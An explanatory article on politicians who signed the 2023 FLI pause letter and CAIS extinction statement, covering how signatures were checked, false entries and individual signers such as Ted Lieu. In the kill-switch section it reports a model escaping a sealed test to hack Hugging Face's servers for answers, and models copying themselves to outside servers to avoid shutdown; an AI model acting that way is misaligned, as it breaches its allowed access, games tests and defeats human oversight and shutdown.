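# Politicians who signed the 2023 AI risk letters

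## What were the two letters, and how were their signatures checked?

In the spring of 2023, two American non-profit organisations published short texts on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and gathered signatures for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter", dated 22 March. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk". Most of the famous signers were scientists and technology executives. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the FLI letter, and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the CAIS statement. Far fewer signers were politicians, in office or retired.

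### What a signer endorsed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, eight days earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If there was no quick agreement, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) pointed out on 29 March that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

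The call for a pause takes up one paragraph of the letter. Legislators who signed also endorsed a programme of regulation: new authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Governments would have to do most of this, so sitting politicians who signed were partly addressing their colleagues.

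It is harder to know how much of the programme any one signer had in mind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI also accepted that not all signers agreed with it "a hundred percent". It did not publish its fuller policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, until 12 April, so a March signature is not evidence of support for them.

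The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It doesn't call for a pause or a law, and it isn't addressed to anyone. CAIS kept it short on purpose. It explained on the statement's web page that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge how many shared that concern. Someone who thought a pause foolish could sign in good conscience, and Altman signed even though a pause would have hit his company first. A politician's CAIS signature is therefore evidence of a belief about how serious the danger is but commits them to very little, whereas an FLI signature is a request for specific action, including action by the state.

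### How many people signed

Both lists changed over time, so any signature count needs a date. Fortune's headline of 29 March gave over 1,100 names for the FLI letter. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the total above 1,800. By 21 September, six months after the letter's date, The Guardian (2023) was reporting more than 30,000. The count was 31,810 in June 2025 and the same in August 2026 on the Future of Life Institute's own page for the letter, which still had a button for adding a name. At least 94 percent of the signatures therefore arrived in the first six months.

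The early totals count only the names FLI displayed, and it had collected more. In its FAQ, first published on 31 March, FLI claimed signatures from over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, far more than the 1,800 signatures Reuters counted that day. FLI kept updating the FAQ, so the higher figures may be a little later. It had also stopped displaying new names by then, for reasons that affect how far the list can be trusted.

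The CAIS list was always shorter. News reports at the launch counted more than 350 signers; CAIS gave no total in its press release. A copy from October 2024 has several hundred names, and some of the descriptions are older than others. Two signers appear as co-founders of xAI, a company that Musk announced in July 2023, so CAIS must have added or revised entries after the launch. But the copy still lists Mustafa Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI, a post he left in March 2024. It therefore doesn't show when a signer held a title such as "minister" or "member".

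### Who counts as a politician

Neither organisation labelled its politicians as such. CAIS gave nearly every signer one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and the second includes a member of Congress, a musician and an astronaut. The early FLI list has no labels. Counting the politicians therefore meant using rules to sort the short descriptions after the names into four categories.

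| Category | Rule | A clear example |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting office-holder | A legislator, minister, or head of state or government when the letter they signed came out | Ted Lieu, member of the US House of Representatives (CAIS) |
| Former office-holder | Someone who had held such an office and had left it by then | Kersti Kaljulaid, former president of Estonia (CAIS) |
| Candidate | Someone who had run for public office without holding one | Andrew Yang, US presidential candidate in 2020 (FLI) |
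| Appointed official | A civil servant, diplomat, regulator or adviser below ministerial rank, counted separately from politicians | Allison Macfarlane, former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (CAIS) |

Audrey Tang had never won an election but counts as a sitting office-holder, because the rule is based on office and Tang was Taiwan's digital minister in May 2023. Tang had left the ministry by the time of the October 2024 copy, but the rule applies as of the date of the statement.

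Members of Britain's House of Lords are harder to classify. Nicholas Fairfax, Lord Fairfax, is a hereditary peer who appears on the CAIS list as a member of the House of Lords. Voters did not elect him, but he counts as a sitting legislator because he has a seat in the Lords, which debates and amends legislation. The title "Lord" doesn't show whether someone has a seat, because the House of Lords Act 1999 removed most hereditary peers from the chamber but let them keep their titles. Another signer, Lord Strathcarron, is listed as "Peer, House of Lords", which is less specific than Fairfax's "Member", so one has to check whether he has a seat.

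Paul Luton, on the early FLI list, is an easier case. He signed as a retired "Labour Party member". Labour has hundreds of thousands of members, and membership is not a public office, so he falls outside all four categories. Yang's entry lists him as co-chair of the Forward Party, but he counts as a candidate because he ran for president.

The count is meant to show how many people with an elected or ministerial career were willing to sign, so it excludes officials below ministerial rank, including some important ones. Andy Weber, who signed the CAIS statement, had been a US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, and probably knew more about catastrophic risk than most legislators do, but he is classed here as an appointed official.

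### False names on the FLI letter

FLI collected signatures through an open form. It had asked people who saw the letter early not to share it until an agreed time, but someone posted it on social media too soon, and strangers found the form before FLI was ready. Names seem to have gone straight onto the public page, with FLI deleting false ones as it noticed them.

One of the false entries listed Xi Jinping as chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, misspelled the name of the People's Republic and added three foreign decorations. Xi would have been the most powerful sitting office-holder on either list if the entry had been genuine. Another false entry was for Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

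Gorrell reported in the magazine Pirate Wires (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*) that Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Altman's name was particularly surprising because signing would have meant asking his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it heard. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted. The rapper Ja Rule's name also appeared near the top. People working in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet".

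The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then froze the displayed list. In a notice above the names, it explained that it was still collecting signatures but would not display them until its vetting caught up, and that it had directly verified the names near the top. In its FAQ of 31 March, FLI admitted that some names had been added "incorrectly and maliciously", said it had improved its process, and repeated that it had directly verified the names at the top.

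FLI did not define where the top of the list ended. That assurance presumably covers Yang, who was sixth in the early copies, but not a retired politician several hundred lines further down. Outside confirmation did not cover the politicians either. A Reuters reporter established that Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI had signed, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

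The false signatures that came to light used the names of people so famous that somebody was bound to notice. An impostor who signed as a little-known former minister from a small country might have escaped notice for years. So the few exposed fakes are a poor guide to how many there were, and the lack of a denial from an obscure politician is weak evidence that he or she signed. FLI's page gives an email address for anyone who believes their signature "has been added in error", but people can only ask for a correction if they find out that their name is there.

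### What FLI's later account of its checks covers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since described its checks on a signatory page that doesn't name a letter. FLI says every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by a member of its data vetting team. It also marks some signatures as "verified", which requires either direct contact with the signer or a public online declaration in which the person says they signed.

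This wording is a general template that FLI attaches to its signatory lists, not an account of how it fixed the problems with the pause letter. It also appears on the list for a different and much older FLI letter, on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI (Future of Life Institute, 2016), and both versions mistakenly print the line about public declarations twice. In the August 2026 copy of the pause letter's own page, FLI gave the address for corrections but described no checks. The template may well describe how FLI treated later signatures on the pause letter, but nothing connects it with the names that went up in March 2023.

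The early list also fits the template badly. Someone reposted it on a blog as *List of Signatories in the Letter*, with 1,377 numbered entries. Craig Peters, chief executive of Getty Images, is both number 13 and number 68, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman appears twice within a dozen lines. A working duplicate filter should have caught both. Many of the lower entries have no description, such as number 857, "John Smith". This could make a count of politicians too low, because it would miss a former member of parliament who left the description blank.

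### How CAIS checked, and what a check can prove

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked signatures before it published its statement. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that CAIS verified signers by email confirmation or personal contact. CAIS does not seem to have had a run of false names like FLI's.

How well an email confirmation verifies a signer depends on the address. A reply from a parliamentary or university account ties the signer to an institution and is hard for an impostor to fake, while a reply from a free webmail account shows only that somebody controls that account. CAIS did not specify in the release which kind it required. The release dates from the day of the launch, so it covers the signers of 30 May and not necessarily those CAIS added later.

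Even a perfect check of this sort shows only whether the person agreed to sign, not whether the description after the name is right. A wrong title hardly matters to most readers of the lists, but it matters a great deal for a count of politicians, because the title is the only reason to include a signer. Parliaments and governments publish the names of their members and ministers, so anyone can check the description against those records even when the signature itself has to be taken on trust. The CAIS list should be checked this way too, since it gives a wrong ministerial title for Luis Videgaray of Mexico.

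### The senator who was not one

The early FLI list has a more obvious error in entry 652 on the blog, which reads "Elias Sundqvist, Retired Senator; Board Member, American Academy of Science; PhD Stanford". No one called Elias Sundqvist has ever sat in the US Senate. Entry 330 has the same description, word for word, after the name of Timothy Wirth, who was a US senator.

The blog alone is weak evidence, because its author could have made the mistake while copying. But another early copy of the list, posted to a Google Groups mailing list under the letter's title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, also gives Sundqvist the senator's description. The two copies appear independent. The mailing-list version includes web addresses that are missing from the blog, such as a company's address for a signer named Brian Mingus, where the blog has a gap between two commas, so whoever made it cannot have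 copied from the blog. The blog includes signers who are missing from the mailing-list version, including Christopher Reardon of Meta, so it cannot have been copied entirely from that version either. The simplest explanation is that two people copied FLI's page at slightly different times and the error was already there. The mailing-list version also includes FLI's heading about the paused list, which dates it to the days of the freeze.

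The wrong description may be a clerical error by FLI rather than Sundqvist's fault, though this is a guess. Sundqvist is listed between an artist and a research engineer, while Wirth is among professors and company founders, so it looks as though FLI sorted Sundqvist by a different description before the wrong one replaced it. Email confirmation would not have caught the error, since Sundqvist may well have signed, and neither would a filter for duplicate names. A human reviewer might have noticed that two retired senators were listed with identical careers.

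The August 2026 copy of FLI's page gives the total but not the names, so it doesn't show whether FLI ever corrected the line. In the early copies, a search for retired senators returns two entries, one of which is wrong. One wrong entry is trivial in a list of more than a thousand names, but it visibly changes the count of politicians because there are few of them.

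## Which politicians signed the FLI pause letter?

At least five people with political careers appear in the early copies of the FLI list, and none of them held office when the letter came out. The best known is Andrew Yang, listed sixth, just after Yuval Noah Harari. The list positions in the table come from the blog copy, *List of Signatories in the Letter*.

| Signer | Place | Political career | Category |
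|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yang | 6 | Sought the Democratic nomination for US president (2020) and for mayor of New York City (2021) | Candidate |
| Danielle Allen | 28 | Sought the Democratic nomination for governor of Massachusetts (2021–22) | Candidate |
| Joan Manuel del Pozo | 157 | Minister of education and universities in the Catalan government (2006) | Former office-holder |
| Teresa Riera Madurell | 183 | Member of the European Parliament for Spain (2004–2014) | Former office-holder |
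| Timothy Wirth | 330 | US representative (1975–1987) and senator (1987–1993) for Colorado | Former office-holder |

### Andrew Yang

Yang's entry describes him as co-chair of the Forward Party, a 2020 presidential candidate, a bestselling author and "Presidential Ambassador of Global Entrepreneurship". This makes him sound more like an office-holder than he was. The ambassadorship was an honorary title that the Obama administration gave to business people, not a diplomatic post. He ran for president only in the Democratic primaries and dropped out in February 2020. The next year he lost the Democratic primary for mayor of New York City. He then founded the Forward Party, a small party intended as an alternative to the Democrats and Republicans.

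Yang had worried about technology and jobs long before the letter. His main proposal in 2020 was to pay every American adult $1,000 a month, because he expected automation to put millions out of work. He made much the same argument when Vanham (2023) interviewed him for Fortune a month after the letter came out, in *‘You can’t trust A.I.’* Yang thought AI could replace the two million Americans who work in call centres, and that the next model, GPT-5, could make a lot of education and a fair amount of employment obsolete. He didn't expect companies to hold back, since they exist to make money for shareholders, not to employ people. He therefore thought that protecting workers was a job for governments "in an ideal world".

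These reasons differ somewhat from the letter's. The letter asks whether we should automate away all the jobs, and it calls for institutions that can cope with economic disruption. But it called for the labs to spend the six-month pause writing safety rules, and six months would be far too short to find new work for two million people. Yang's hopes for the pause were modest. According to Vanham, he wanted "meaningful conversations" about what AI would do. He came closer to the letter's main concern when he talked about trust. He said that even developers sometimes cannot explain how a system reached its answer, so a company can only use AI "and hope for the best", and should at least tell its customers that it is doing so.

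He sounded more alarmed in Fox Business' *Former presidential candidate warns AI could ‘destroy us’*. There he called Musk's worries about AI "spot on", said the US government was decades behind, and asked for a public body dedicated to AI, which is also one of the letter's requests.

Yang's signature is about as certain as any on the list. He was among the signatories near the top whom FLI claimed to have verified directly, and Vanham's article presents Yang's wish for a pause as his reason for signing.

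### Three former office-holders

Wirth, a Democrat, held the most senior office of the five. In 1988 he helped arrange the Senate hearing at which the climate scientist James Hansen testified that global warming had begun, so he had already seen scientists warn Congress about a problem it was not ready to act on. After leaving the Senate he served as an under secretary of state and then ran the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work. His entry includes none of this, not even which senate he sat in, but the name and the Stanford doctorate leave little doubt that he is the former US senator.

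Riera Madurell is a computer scientist and politician. As a Spanish Socialist in the European Parliament, she steered through the legislation for Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme. The list gives her affiliations as "UIB/BSC", the University of the Balearic Islands and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose director, Mateo Valero, also signed. It mentions her political career only at the end, as "Pormer MEP", so a search for "former" would miss her.

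Del Pozo's entry has "Spain" after his name and then "Prof. of Philisiphy, Exminister of Education and Universities", which reads as if he had been a minister in the Spanish government. He actually ran the education and universities department of the Generalitat, the government of Catalonia, for some months in 2006. English speakers translate his Catalan title, *conseller*, as either "minister" or "councillor". He counts as a former office-holder because the rule covers ministers without requiring that the government be national. Anyone counting only national politicians and members of the European Parliament would have to decide whether to leave him out.

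Del Pozo and Riera Madurell both signed as professors, and the letter probably reached them through universities. Del Pozo taught philosophy at the University of Girona, and the next name on the list is Albert Sabater, who directed an observatory for AI ethics at the same university. Several of the best-known AI researchers in Catalonia are also near the top of the list. None of this suggests that the letter circulated in parliaments or parties.

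All three had also left the offices in the table years before signing: Riera Madurell nine years earlier, del Pozo about seventeen and Wirth thirty. They had no voters to answer to or party leaders to consult, so signing carried much less political risk for them than it would have for a serving minister.

### How good is the evidence for these three?

The evidence for their signatures is weaker than for Yang's. Their names were well below those that FLI said it had verified directly, and none of them is known to have publicly discussed signing. Their descriptions are accurate apart from the spelling, but anyone could have looked those details up.

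Comparing copies of the list provides some support. SchoolsCompared (2023), a website about schools in the United Arab Emirates, printed the list on 29 March 2023. Its copy is probably older than the blog's, because it lacks nearly 200 entries that the blog has, including Craig Peters of Getty Images. But it includes Noam Shazeer, then chief executive of the chatbot company Character.AI, who is missing from the blog's copy. FLI had presumably deleted him in the meantime, either because the signature was false or because he asked. Wirth, Riera Madurell and del Pozo appear in both copies with the same wording, so they stayed on the list through at least one round of deletions.

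That is only modest support, since false signatures in little-known names were the least likely to be discovered. Still, an impostor who wanted attention is unlikely to have chosen del Pozo. It is reasonable to believe that all three signed, though this is less certain than that Yang did.

### Danielle Allen

Allen certainly signed, but she is harder to classify. The list describes her only as a Harvard professor and the director of a centre for ethics there. However, she had campaigned for the Democratic nomination for governor of Massachusetts, withdrawing in February 2022, seven months before the primary.

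There are two reasons to leave Allen out. She never reached a ballot, whereas Yang ran in primaries. Including her would also make the number of candidates depend partly on which signers are famous. Her campaign is well known, but nobody has checked the biographies of the other thousand or so signers for lost elections, and some of the professors and company founders among them may well have run for a city council or a parliament.

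She still counts as a candidate, because the rule is about running for office and she campaigned publicly for months. The total for candidates is a minimum, since some signatories may not mention that they ran. This is less of a problem for office-holders, because people who have been senators or ministers usually mention it.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) confirms that she signed. It lists her among the letter's most prominent signatories and includes a statement from her. In the statement, she praised "public sector leaders" for taking on the job of governing AI, listed what they had to do, such as blocking bad actors and keeping human control over new capabilities, and urged them not to slow down. She didn't repeat the call for a pause. She discussed government more than most of the others whose statements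 FLI printed, which is unsurprising given that she had wanted to run a state.

### Appointed officials

Several other signers had worked in or for governments without being politicians. James Phillips had been a special adviser on science and technology to the British prime minister. Geoffrey Odlum was a retired American diplomat, and Martin Rauchbauer had been Austria's "tech ambassador", a diplomat who deals with technology companies. Eugenio Vargas Garcia was still doing similar work for Brazil, and his entry lists the Brazilian consulate in San Francisco as his employer. An ombudsman at Brazil's patent office and an auditor at the country's federal court of accounts also signed.

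Among the early signatories, Vargas Garcia came closest to being a serving member of a government. But he was a diplomat giving his own opinion, and his signature did not commit Brazil to anything.

Some of these people probably had more influence on AI policy than the politicians did. The clearest case is Ian Hogarth, signatory number 650, listed as "Co-author State of AI Report". He held no government post in March 2023, but that June the British government chose him to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became the AI Safety Institute.

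### The other 30,000 names

Apart from the false entry for Xi Jinping, no entry in the early copies describes a serving legislator, minister, or head of state or government. These copies cover the first 1,341 entries, on the blog, and the 26 that follow them in the mailing-list copy of the Future of Life Institute's page. This does not establish that no serving politician signed.

The main problem is that the early copies include only about 4 percent of the signatures. Each has fewer than 1,400 entries, while the total on the Future of Life Institute's page is 31,810. The true share is slightly smaller, because at least 25 people appear twice on the blog. No fuller copy has been found, so an unknown number of members of parliament could be among the other 30,000 names.

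The early signatories are also not a random sample of the rest, because they signed within days and many had been approached directly by FLI or a colleague. A serving legislator may take longer to sign than a professor, since they may want to talk to staff or party leaders first, particularly about a letter that asks governments to impose a moratorium. Legislators who signed would therefore tend to have signed later, after FLI had stopped displaying new names.

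Even the early copies may include a politician who is easy to miss because the entry gives only a name. The blog has more than a hundred such entries. One is for Kay Firth-Butterfield, presumably the lawyer who led the World Economic Forum's work on AI, so even people prominent in AI policy could be listed without a description.

An English-language search found no legislators who had announced that they signed, though it would have missed an announcement in Spanish or Korean. FLI's own publicity is better evidence. In September 2023, FLI published statements from eight prominent signers, none of whom held office. By then it was urging lawmakers to require registration of large computing clusters and licences for advanced AI, so a sitting legislator's name would have helped. It is therefore unlikely that a well-known serving politician had signed, at least with FLI's knowledge, but this is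 weak evidence about obscure ones.

In April 2023, members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act responded to the FLI letter with their own public call to action on very powerful AI. They "took note" of the letter and described its signers as "hundreds of academics, experts, and business leaders", which suggests that not many of the members had signed it themselves. They also reached a conclusion close to one of the letter's: the AI Act dealt with specific risky uses, and powerful general-purpose systems needed further rules. Because they were negotiating the Act, they could try to write those rules themselves, so they had less need than a retired senator to sign the letter.

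## Which politicians signed the CAIS statement?

At least eight people who had held national office signed the CAIS statement, and five of them were still in office when it came out. The most prominent is Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, who is seventh on the list. The wording in the table comes from the October 2024 copy of the list on the Center for AI Safety's website.

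| Signer | Wording on the list | Office | Who chose them | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu | Congressman, US House of Representatives | US representative for California (since 2015) | Voters in his district | Sitting office-holder |
| Audrey Tang | Digitalminister.tw and Chair of National Institute of Cyber Security | Taiwan's minister of digital affairs (2022–2024) | The president, on the premier's recommendation | Sitting office-holder |
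| Lord Fairfax | Member, House of Lords | Member of the House of Lords (from 2015) | Fellow peers, in a by-election | Sitting office-holder |
| Lord Strathcarron | Peer, House of Lords | Member of the House of Lords (from 2022) | Fellow peers, in a by-election | Sitting office-holder |
| Martin Rees | Professor of Physics, Cambridge University | Member of the House of Lords (from 2005) | The Crown, which gave him a life peerage | Sitting office-holder |
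| Baburam Bhattarai | Former Prime Minister of Nepal, Society of Nepalese Architects | Prime minister (2011–2013) | Parliament | Former office-holder |
| Kersti Kaljulaid | Former President of the Republic of Estonia | President (2016–2021) | Parliament | Former office-holder |
| Luis Videgaray | Senior Lecturer, MIT; Former Minister of Interior and Exterior Relations of Mexico | Finance minister (2012–2016), foreign minister (2017–2018) | The president | Former office-holder |

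Official pages confirm Lieu's office. The dates for the other seven are general biographical knowledge, not the result of a check against official records.

The count of eight politicians is a minimum, because the copy of the list stops at a button for showing more names. Kaljulaid had signed by launch day, when The Decoder's *Existential risk* named her, and Lieu had signed by 20 June 2023. Some of the others may have signed later.

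### Why did Lieu sign?

Lieu seems never to have said publicly why he signed, but he talked about AI a great deal that year, so one can make a reasonable guess.

Ted Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford, which is rare in Congress. As Selvin recounts in *Congressman Ted Lieu* (2023), he served as a lawyer in the Air Force, then sat on the city council of Torrance, near Los Angeles, and spent nine years in the California legislature. In January 2023 he wrote in The New York Times about the dangers of unregulated AI. His examples were serious harms, but none that could cause human extinction: driverless cars that crash, political deepfakes, and facial recognition that misidentifies people of color.

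In April, a month before the statement, he introduced a bill to bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The bill had co-sponsors from both parties.

Lieu came closest to giving his reasons in a speech to the Rotary Club of Beverly Hills that August. According to the Beverly Hills Courier's *Rep. Lieu Sounds AI Warning Bell in BH Rotary Speech* (2023), he sorted AI into three "buckets": AI that can destroy the world, AI that can kill an individual, and AI that harms society, for instance by discriminating in hiring. He gave automated weapons as his example of the first and offered the nuclear bill as the remedy. He also said that AI was a tool and not sentient.

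Many of the scientists on the list worried instead that AI systems could become more capable than people and escape their control. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a legislator mainly worried about nuclear war could sign it too. Nuclear war may have been Lieu's main worry in 2023, although a short speech to a local club is weak evidence of what he believed.

A year later, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that he was still concerned about existential risks. He and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had put a requirement for human control over nuclear launches into the House version of the annual defense bill. He was also looking at whether AI could give someone instructions for a chemical or biological weapon, but had no remedy to offer yet. "We're still gathering data and trying to explore," he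 said.

### From commissions to a kill switch

Lieu's first major AI bill after the statement was the National AI Commission Act, which he introduced with Republican and Democratic colleagues on 20 June 2023. It would have set up a commission of 20 experts, half chosen by each party, to report on any urgent regulation within six months, make full recommendations after a year and follow up a year later. Lieu said members of Congress had to be humble about how much they didn't know, according to *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), an article his office republished. The article also described him as "apparently the only elected official" to have signed the CAIS statement by then.

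He was wary of regulating too much. He told TIME that summer that if a rule would harm innovation and other countries weren't adopting it, the United States shouldn't either "unless we actually have to".

Congress didn't pass the commission bill, but Lieu took on a similar role. In February 2024, House leaders from both parties set up a task force on AI, with Lieu and the California Republican Jay Obernolte as co-chairs. That December, it published a report with 85 recommendations. The task force ended with that Congress, and in December 2025 House Democrats started their own commission, which Lieu co-chairs with Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee.

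The Democrats' commission covers much more than extreme risks. In the Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), Lieu talked about innovation, competitiveness, chip sales to China and deepfakes. He called for "sensible guardrails" against significant harm but did not mention extinction. He had been blunter in a TEDx talk in Los Angeles a month earlier. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk* (2025), he called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible and, as in Beverly Hills, listed AI that can destroy the world first among the dangers. He compared the situation with the 1930s, when the United States gave its drug regulator modern powers only after a medicine containing antifreeze had killed more than 100 people.

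By 2026 Lieu was willing to turn down a bipartisan compromise. In June Obernolte, his former co-chair, published a draft AI bill with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee declined to support the bill, saying in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. If a system might cause catastrophic harm, the secretary of homeland security could order its developer to take any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The government's response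 would have to match the severity of the incident, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records needed to investigate them. The bill would apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), on the website of Lieu's office.

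Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, based his case on two recent events. OpenAI gave a model a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment, and the model broke out, reached the internet and penetrated the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers. Lieu stressed that the model wasn't malicious: "It was just trying to finish its homework." He found this more frightening than malice, because an ordinary goal had been enough to produce dangerous behaviour. The second event was a Commerce Department order in June that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu concluded that the government still lacks a proper way to stop a dangerous model, since officials had to use an export-control law not designed for the purpose, with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a shutdown.

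In his 2023 speech in Beverly Hills, Lieu described AI as a tool that people could use for good or bad purposes. In 2026 he wrote about systems that take dangerous actions nobody asked for, which is much closer to the scientists' worry, and he wanted the government to be able to stop them.

In October 2026, the Office of Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence* page carried an article in which critics of the bill called such proposals more political theatre than workable policy, and pointed to technical problems and unanswered questions about liability. One technical problem is that a company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy running somewhere else. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, noted that models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. A developer also could not recall a model that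 people have already downloaded. A kill switch would therefore help most if someone used it before a system had spread.

Lieu cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. But an off switch is hard to oppose in the abstract, and the poll doesn't show that voters support giving the homeland security secretary the power to use it.

House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November 2026. Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026) describes the post as fourth-ranking and reports that he won it unopposed. The Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026) reports that he takes over in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that he wants the House to pass the kill switch bill before then.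 If Congress doesn't pass the bill by the end of the session, it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it.

### Audrey Tang

Tang was the only serving member of a national government on the list. Tang, a programmer who came to politics through Taiwan's open-government movement, joined the cabinet in 2016 as a minister without portfolio and became the first head of the Ministry of Digital Affairs in August 2022.

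The list's entry for Tang gives the web address "Digitalminister.tw", so a search for "Minister of" would miss it. Tang left the ministry in May 2024, but a January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page still had the same description.

Tang's ministry ran "alignment assemblies", where members of the public discussed what they wanted from AI and how to govern it. One in 2024 dealt with AI-generated scams and false information online. Tang also wrote a book with the economist Glen Weyl, *Plurality* (2024), about using technology to help people with different views cooperate. This work is about who should make decisions on AI, and it has less to do with extinction than Lieu's nuclear and kill switch bills do.

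### The two hereditary peers

Fairfax and Strathcarron owed their seats to an exception in the House of Lords Act 1999, which let 92 hereditary peers stay as a temporary compromise. If one of them died or retired, other hereditary peers could stand in a by-election for the seat. Depending on the vacancy, either the sitting hereditary peers of one party or the whole House voted.

Fairfax won his by-election in 2015 and Strathcarron won his in 2022, both as Conservatives. Strathcarron therefore had a seat in May 2023, although the wording of his entry is vague. Neither man had stood in a public election, so the 2023 article was right to treat Lieu as the only elected official in the ordinary sense.

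The compromise lasted until 2026, when Parliament passed a law removing the remaining hereditary peers from the House of Lords at the end of that spring's session. Fairfax's and Strathcarron's inherited titles no longer give them seats. The government gave some of the departing peers life peerages, which allowed them to return. Either man could still be a member only if he received one.

### Office-holders listed under other occupations

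Martin Rees is easy to miss in a search by title because he is listed as a professor of physics at Cambridge. He is also Lord Rees of Ludlow and has sat in the House of Lords since 2005 as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party. He was therefore a sitting legislator when the statement came out, as Fairfax was. As a life peer, he was not affected by the 2026 law.

Rees had also thought about the subject for longer than any other politician on the list. In 2003 he published *Our Final Century*, a book about how science and technology might end civilisation. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who both also signed the CAIS statement. He almost certainly signed because of this work rather than because of his seat.

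Jason Burnett, a more marginal case, signed as chair of the board of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large American charity that his grandparents founded. He was mayor of Carmel-by-the-Sea, a small town in California, from 2012 to 2016. The count doesn't cover mayors, and he doesn't qualify as a candidate because he won his election.

Such entries may simply reflect how signers described themselves. A 2024 printout of the Center for AI Safety's page includes the sign-up form, which asks for a title and an affiliation. Someone with several jobs would probably give the one most relevant to AI or the one that took up most of their time. Rees and Burnett could be identified because their other careers are well known. Most of the several hundred signers are academics, and some may have served a term in parliament that few readers outside their own country would know about.

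### Three former leaders

Bhattarai was a leader of Nepal's Maoists, who fought a ten-year war against the state before joining mainstream politics. He became prime minister in 2011. His entry mentions an architects' society because he trained as an architect before he went into politics. He was a member of parliament until 2022, when he did not stand again, so he had been out of office for only a few months when he signed.

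Kaljulaid's office was more ceremonial than his. Parliament elects Estonia's president, who represents the country but does not run the government. She had been out of office for about a year and a half when she signed. Her best-known post since then is president of the Estonian Olympic Committee.

The clearest mistake about a politician on the CAIS list is in Videgaray's entry, which describes him as a former "Minister of Interior and Exterior Relations". He was Mexico's foreign minister, and "Exterior Relations" is a literal translation of the ministry's Spanish name, *Relaciones Exteriores*. His other cabinet post was finance, which the entry leaves out, and he was never interior minister. That error is considerable because Mexico's interior ministry handles domestic politics and, in those years, was also in charge of the federal police.

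The same words appear in both 2024 copies of the list, so the mistake was on CAIS's own page. The literal translation suggests that a Spanish speaker, perhaps Videgaray's assistant, wrote the description, but this is a guess. The mistake doesn't change the count, since he was a minister either way. By 2023 he was running a project on AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so he also had a professional interest in AI.

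### Appointed officials

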